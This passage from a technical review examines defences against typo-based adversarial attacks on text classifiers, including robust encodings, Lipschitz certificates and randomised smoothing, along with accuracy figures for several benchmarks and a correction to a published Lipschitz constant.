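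| Yelp (two labels) | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |

MockingBERT lost less accuracy on clean text than robust encodings did, and it handled attacks involving spaces far better. But on SST-2, where texts are short, robust encodings were 16 points ahead against attacks that didn't involve spaces.

The attack was weak. It edited at most ten words, chosen by how strongly each word indicates a label in the dataset, and tried four random edits for each. When Jezabek and Singh raised the limit to 40 words, undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 26.6%, compared with 60.6% under the ten-word limit. A stronger attack might lower MockingBERT's figures considerably. For robust encodings, the exact check limits how far accuracy can fall as long as the attacker doesn't add or remove spaces.

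Google researchers Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to whole words in *RETVec*. They trained a small model to turn each word into 256 numbers, so that a word and its misspellings have similar vectors. They report that classifiers using it were significantly more resilient to typos and adversarial attacks. But the vectors still differ, so an attacker can keep searching for the spelling that does the most harm. A defender could in principle draw an interval box around the vectors of a word's misspellings, and small boxes would make the bounds tighter.

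In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They trained its text encoder to give an altered caption nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. At each training step, a fast attack tested 50 random positions in the caption, then 50 random characters at the most harmful position.

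Accuracy on AG News under a one-edit Charmer attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random edits achieved about half of this gain. Unrestricted training edits also reduced the model's accuracy on images, so the researchers excluded edits that produced a new English word. Such an edit can change which object a caption describes, and the caption's vector should then change too.

*Kronecker Embeddings (2026)* builds each token's representation from its bytes and their positions, so changing one letter leaves most of the representation intact. In a small test, a language model's predictions changed less under typos with this method than with byte-pair encoding. The test used only substitutions and swaps, which leave the other letters in place. Inserting a letter near the start of a word shifts all the later letters, so it should disturb the representation more.

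### Correction by language models

Large language models can use context to correct text much better than the 2019 recogniser, but their behaviour on every altered sentence is harder to establish. In *Large Language Model Sentinel (2024)*, a language model rewrites the input before a second model classifies it. The first model is allowed to replace, delete, add or reorder words, and is instructed to rewrite attacked sentences so that the second model labels them correctly. It therefore does part of the classification itself, and an attacker can try to mislead it too.

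*Adversarial Text Purification (2024)* also rewrites attacked text with a language model. Its prompt has places for both the correct label and the wrong label the attack produced. A defender who receives a new message doesn't know the correct label, so results obtained using it would overstate the protection in practice.

Correction can also change the meaning. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* gives examples from KoGEC, a translation model adapted to correct Korean. KoGEC repaired simple errors but missed typos that had produced other valid syllables. It turned a badly damaged question about "accounting information" into a fluent question about "information".

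The same researchers therefore left the text unchanged and looked for signs of typos inside the language model. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could recognise types of typo that it had not seen in training. A random question with typos scored higher than a random clean one between 90% and 94% of the time, on average across types. The system lets the model reason step by step only when it detects a likely typo, which saves computation on clean questions. The test used random typos, but an attacker could look for ones that avoid detection.

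*MaskPure (2024)* randomly hides parts of a text and fills them in again before classification. It defines certified robustness as a correct prediction, with high probability, for every text that differs from the original in at most d tokens. Such a certificate would cover an attacker who can make a limited number of edits, but it would cover edits to every word only if d were as large as the number of tokens in the text.

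## Certificates that limit the total number of edits

A classifier has a certified radius of r on a text if a proof shows that no text within r edits gets a different label. The edits can be anywhere in the text, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a list of allowed misspellings or a rule about first letters. The texts within the radius form a ball around the original that is usually far too large to list. A Lipschitz bound certifies the ball by limiting how much one edit can change the classifier's score. Randomised smoothing certifies it by taking a vote over the classifier's labels for randomly altered copies of the text.

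### How far one edit can move the margin

Suppose that inserting, deleting or substituting one character never changes the margin by more than G, which is called a Lipschitz constant. Then k edits change the margin by at most kG, so a text with margin g keeps its label as long as kG is less than g. The certified radius is g/G, rounded down, although the last edit could produce a tie if g/G is a whole number.

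Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate G for networks that turn each character into a vector, apply convolutional layers with ReLUs, add up the outputs over all positions and take a weighted sum for each label. Their method, LipsLev, multiplies one factor per layer. With a single convolutional layer,

G = M(E) × M(K) × ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖.

M(E) is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. The last factor is the distance between the final weights of the correct label y and those of a wrong label ŷ.

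M(K) belongs to the convolutional layer. If its windows hold q characters, the layer has q matrices K₁, …, K_q, one for each place in the window, and

M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + ‖K₂‖ + … + ‖K_q‖,

where ‖Kᵢ‖ is the most that Kᵢ can stretch a vector. As the window slides along the text, a character occupies each place once, so substituting it can change the outputs by at most M(K) times the change in its vector.

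If M(E) = 0.5, the windows span three characters with matrix norms of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the last factor is 0.5, then M(K) = 1.6 and G = 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. A text with a margin of 1.0 therefore has a certified radius of two edits.

### Insertions and deletions need a larger constant

The published formula is correct for substitutions but gives too small a value for some insertions and deletions. Deleting a character moves its neighbours to different positions in the window, which can change the outputs by more than the formula allows.

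In a counterexample, "a" has the value 1 and "b" has the value −1. A single filter reads windows of ten characters with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and its final weight is 1. Then M(E) = 2, M(K) = 10 and G = 20. In a long text "ababab…", each window that starts with "a" gives 10, and each window that starts with "b" gives −10, which the ReLU turns into 0. Deleting one "a" from the middle removes ten windows whose outputs total 50 and creates nine windows across the join whose outputs total 20, so the margin changes by 30.

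The proof's mistake is to compare sequences inside the network using a distance that counts inserting a vector of zeros as no change. But the insertion separates the neighbouring characters, which can change a convolutional layer's output.

For one convolutional layer, a larger factor repairs the bound. Choose any place t in the window and replace M(K) with

the sum over i = 1, …, q of (1 + |i − t|) × ‖Kᵢ‖.

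Deleting a character replaces the q windows that contained it with q − 1 windows that span the join. Each new window can be paired with an old one that matches it on one side of the join, leaving unpaired the old window that had the deleted character at place t. Place i then counts once for the unpaired window and once for each of the |i − t| pairs that differ at that place. Insertions are the same in reverse.

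In the three-character example, t = 2 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 instead of 1.6. This raises G to 0.6 and reduces the certified radius from two to one. For windows of ten characters with equal norms, the repaired constant is 3.5 times the published one.

### Lipschitz results on news articles

Normal training produces networks with a large G. On SST-2, one such network had a G of 129, and the method certified none of the reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps the calculated G at or below 1. Adding a penalty for large G instead produced networks that either could almost never be certified or almost always predicted the same label.

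The table shows accuracy in per cent on AG News, for a network with a standard accuracy of 74.80%.

| Method | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer attack | 62.20 | 46.47 |
| Exhaustive check | 62.07 | did not finish |
| Interval bounds | 29.10 | not applicable |
| Lipschitz bound, published constant | 38.80 | 13.93 |

The Lipschitz bound took 0.0097 seconds per article, about 3,000 times faster than the exhaustive check. Across all the datasets and versions of the method, it was between 900 and 138,000 times faster.

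Because of the error in the constant, the figures of 38.80% and 13.93% are proven only for substitutions. The exhaustive check found 62.07% of the articles to be safe, which makes it plausible that at least 38.80% are safe from any single edit. No comparable evidence supports the 13.93% figure for two edits.

The method did best on Fake-News, whose articles are long. With the published constant, one version certified 88.93% of articles at one edit and 4.27% at ten. Adding convolutional layers lowered standard and certified accuracy on both datasets tested, AG News and SST-2.

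### A vote among copies with missing words

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. It works with any classifier because it needs only the predictions. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier. If two texts are similar, their altered copies often coincide, so the votes cannot differ much.

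In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) made the copies by deleting each element of a sequence independently with probability p. The elements can be characters, bytes or whole words. This group, based mainly at the University of Melbourne, is not the one that developed interval bounds for typos in 2019.

Take two texts that differ in one substituted word. With probability p, a copy loses that word, and what remains is equally likely to have come from either text. The share of votes for any label can therefore differ by at most 1 − p. With r substitutions, all r words have to disappear, which happens with probability p^r, so the shares differ by at most 1 − p^r. Let μ be the winning label's share of the votes on the original text. If there are two labels, the winner keeps its majority when

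μ − (1 − p^r) > ½.

The certified radius is therefore log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this gives 5.67, so the radius is five.

Random deletions also protect against an attacker who inserts words. If the attacker inserts one word, each copy loses it with probability p and then looks like a copy of the original, so the winner's share is at least pμ. This is at least μ − (1 − p), the lower bound for a substitution. A similar argument covers deleted words. For mixed edits, the proof uses the longest sequence of elements that both texts contain in the same order.

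If the elements are characters, swapping two neighbours counts for no more than one substitution, even though the Levenshtein distance between the two texts is two. This is because deleting either of the swapped characters from both texts makes the texts identical.

Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius r, because p^r must exceed ½. The maximum is six edits for p = 0.9 and 138 for p = 0.995. Certifying more edits requires the classifier to work with less of the text.

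The number of possible copies doubles with each added element, so the vote uses only a sample of them. The Melbourne group used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to put a lower limit on μ. Each certificate therefore takes 5,000 runs of the classifier and holds with 95% confidence.

### Radii for programs, reviews and emails

The 2023 experiments tested malware detectors on Windows programs, which are long sequences of bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, standard accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. Certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Checking every program within that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum but only about 0.06% of a file.

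*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text by deleting whole words, and extended the certificate to more than two labels. It used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On AG News, standard accuracy was 93.33% with smoothing and 94.84% without, and the median radius was two words. On satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, the median radius was eight words.

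Long texts stay recognisable with a larger share of their words missing than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the deletion rate by length, so that copies keep roughly the same number of words however long the text is. This makes the proof harder, because inserting one word changes the deletion rate for all the others. The original and edited texts can still produce the same copies, but with different probabilities, so the proof assumes that the votes are distributed among those copies in the least favourable way. AdaptDel+ tunes the number of words kept for each range of lengths.

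Each cell gives standard accuracy in per cent, then the average certified radius in words.

| Texts | Average words | No smoothing | Fixed rate (CERT-ED) | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five labels | 134 | 69.25 / – | 58.57 / 0.75 | 56.98 / 0.99 | 56.22 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.48 / – | 88.26 / 2.35 | 87.99 / 2.86 | 88.06 / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (emails) | 228 | 98.02 / – | 97.81 / 5.03 | 97.73 / 6.25 | 96.93 / 12.35 |
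| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16 / – | 98.20 / 4.94 | 97.88 / 5.65 | 95.09 / 10.69 |

The paper's table labels the IMDB rows "SpamAssassin" and the SpamAssassin rows "Yelp", but its other results make the correct labels clear. Certifying a text with either adaptive version took 1.8 to 4.1 seconds on average.

A misspelt word counts as one substitution, however badly it is misspelt. The average radius for spam emails is 12 words, and it covers changes to first letters, capitals and punctuation, the edits that defeated robust encodings. Inserting a space counts as two edits because it turns one word into two.

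Smoothing also gave some protection against an actual attack. One attack in the AdaptDel experiments made small character edits within words, using up to 3,000 model queries per review. On 200 IMDB reviews, it lowered the smoothed model's accuracy from 88.5% to 54.0% and an adversarially trained model's accuracy from 94.0% to 48.5%.

Deleting single characters damages a text more than deleting words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the 2023 smoothing method to their own networks and deleted 90% of the characters. On AG News, standard accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and only 4.60% of articles had a certificate for one edit. On SST-2, smoothing certified 22.40% of reviews, while the Lipschitz bound certified 14.57%. These results probably understate what smoothing can do, because it normally requires training on texts with missing characters, and these networks had not been trained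 that way.

### A total radius against an edit in every word

The attacker in the main setting may edit every word once, so the radius a certificate needs grows with the length of the text. For example, two substitutions and two swaps of adjacent letters can turn "the movie was miserable" into "tqe mvoie wqs misreable". The Levenshtein distance between them is six, because each swap counts as two edits. A 20-word sentence with a swap in every word can need a radius of 40.

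A ball of radius six around "the movie was miserable" is much larger than B(x), which has 431,842,320 members, because substituting six of the sentence's twenty letters alone gives about 9.5 × 10¹² strings, about 22,000 times as many.

Some of these strings are ordinary sentences with a different meaning, such as "The movie was memorable", which is three substitutions away from the original. A classifier with a certified radius of three or more on the original must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. B(x) does not contain "The movie was memorable", because all three substitutions fall in one word. The problem is worse when the radius counts words. The RS-Del paper points out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one word apart.

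If every word of an L-word text may change, a certificate must cover L word substitutions. A ball of that radius around the text contains every L-word text, so the certificate can hold only if the classifier gives them all the same label, whatever method produces the proof.

Counting characters avoids this extreme, but smoothing then has to delete nearly every character. Even if each swap counts as one edit, covering a swap in each of L words requires a deletion rate p for which p^L exceeds ½. For 20 words, p must be above 96.6%, which leaves about four characters of a 120-character sentence on average. A longer sentence needs a higher deletion rate, so it also keeps only about four characters.

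These certificates are useful against an attacker who can change only a few words of a long text, but can change them in any way. They don't cover a spammer who lightly misspells every word, because the number of edits exceeds the certified radius.

### Smoothing each word over its synonyms

Smoothing can cover changes to every word if the random copies reflect how the attacker may change each word. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) does this for synonyms. It gives each word w a set P(w) of similar words, and makes each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random member of its set.

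Let q_w be the smallest share of P(w) that also belongs to the set of one of w's synonyms. (The theorem requires a word's set and those of its synonyms to be the same size.) When the attacker replaces w, the random draws for the old and new word can still agree with probability at least q_w. The draws are independent, so if every word changes, whole copies can agree with probability at least q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L. With two labels, the winner keeps its majority if

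μ − (1 − q₁q₂…q_L) > ½.

Even with a unanimous vote, a certificate requires the product to stay above ½. Long reviews can meet this requirement because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms links at most 100 words, each word's set is the whole group, so replacing one word with another leaves the set unchanged. In larger groups, each word's set contains only the 100 words closest to it, and overlaps can be below 1. A review with 200 words of overlap 1 and 30 words of overlap 0.98 has a product of 0.55, just enough for a certificate if the vote is unanimous.

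On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews for a smoothed BERT, even when an attacker could change every word. An attack lowered an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With a convolutional network, smoothing certified 81.16% of reviews, slightly more than the 79.74% and 78.74% certified by the two methods based on interval bounds. Smoothing's certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, at 24.92%, but still higher than that of interval bounds, which reached at most 14.00%.

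Certified accuracy is lower when the sets are too small or too large. With at most 20 words per set, the convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB was only 65.58%, because the sets overlapped too little. With up to 1,000, it was 65.13%, because the replacements changed the meaning so much that standard accuracy fell from about 88% to 67.54%.

### Whether word-by-word smoothing could cover typos

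The obvious set for a typo attack contains every spelling within one edit of the word. The sets for "movie" and "mqvie" each contain 182 spellings but share only 29: the 26 that differ from "movie" at most in the second letter, plus "mvie", "moqvie" and "mqovie". This 16% overlap is well below the 50% needed to certify even one misspelt word.

Larger sets would increase the overlap. For a sentence of 20 words, the geometric mean of the overlaps has to exceed 96.6%, so a word and its misspellings must have almost the same random replacements. If their sets are identical, every version of the sentence gets the same vote, and proving this requires no sampling. But robust encoding, which assigns each set a fixed code, gives the same guarantee faster than smoothing because it runs the classifier only once.

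Ye and colleagues mention a naive way to cover words outside the synonym lists by making the "unknown" symbol a synonym of every word. Most typos would become this symbol. But every word's replacement set would then have to overlap almost completely with the symbol's. If each overlap is 96.6%, any two words in the vocabulary share at least 93% of their replacements, and the classifier can hardly tell them apart.

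Smoothing might still help with the few words that have several codes under a robust encoding. It would add little on short texts, because Jones and colleagues could already check nearly all combinations of those codes exactly.

### Transformers and large language models

Lipschitz certificates for edit distance do not yet extend to transformers. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* presents LipsLev in its section on language models, but LipsLev covers only convolutional classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and that a tokeniser would need its own constant.

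Smoothing applies to large language models because it needs only their answers. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) hides random words, fills the gaps with similar words and takes a vote on the model's answers. Its certificates cover word substitutions but not insertions or deletions. The method first uses a language model to keep only the most important words, and the certified radius applies to this shortened text. A typo in the original could change which words the model keeps, and the certificate does not account for this.

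CluCERT also discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, then counts the votes of the rest. The theorem limits how much the vote shares can change among all copies, but the certificate applies this limit to only the copies that remain. If half the copies remain, a shift of ten percentage points among all copies can become twenty among those counted. The certified radii may therefore be too large.

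*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measured the accuracy of a classifier of texts and images when random tokens replace parts of its prompt. With no noise added to the images, accuracy was 100% with no tokens replaced, 75.71% with a tenth replaced, 32.38% with a quarter and 3.81% with half. By the overlap argument, certifying robustness to even one changed token requires a replacement rate above about one half. The paper's certificates instead cover an attacker who can only add tokens to the end of the prompt. Smoothing then leaves the original prompt intact, and accuracy was 88.84% with half of the added tokens replaced.
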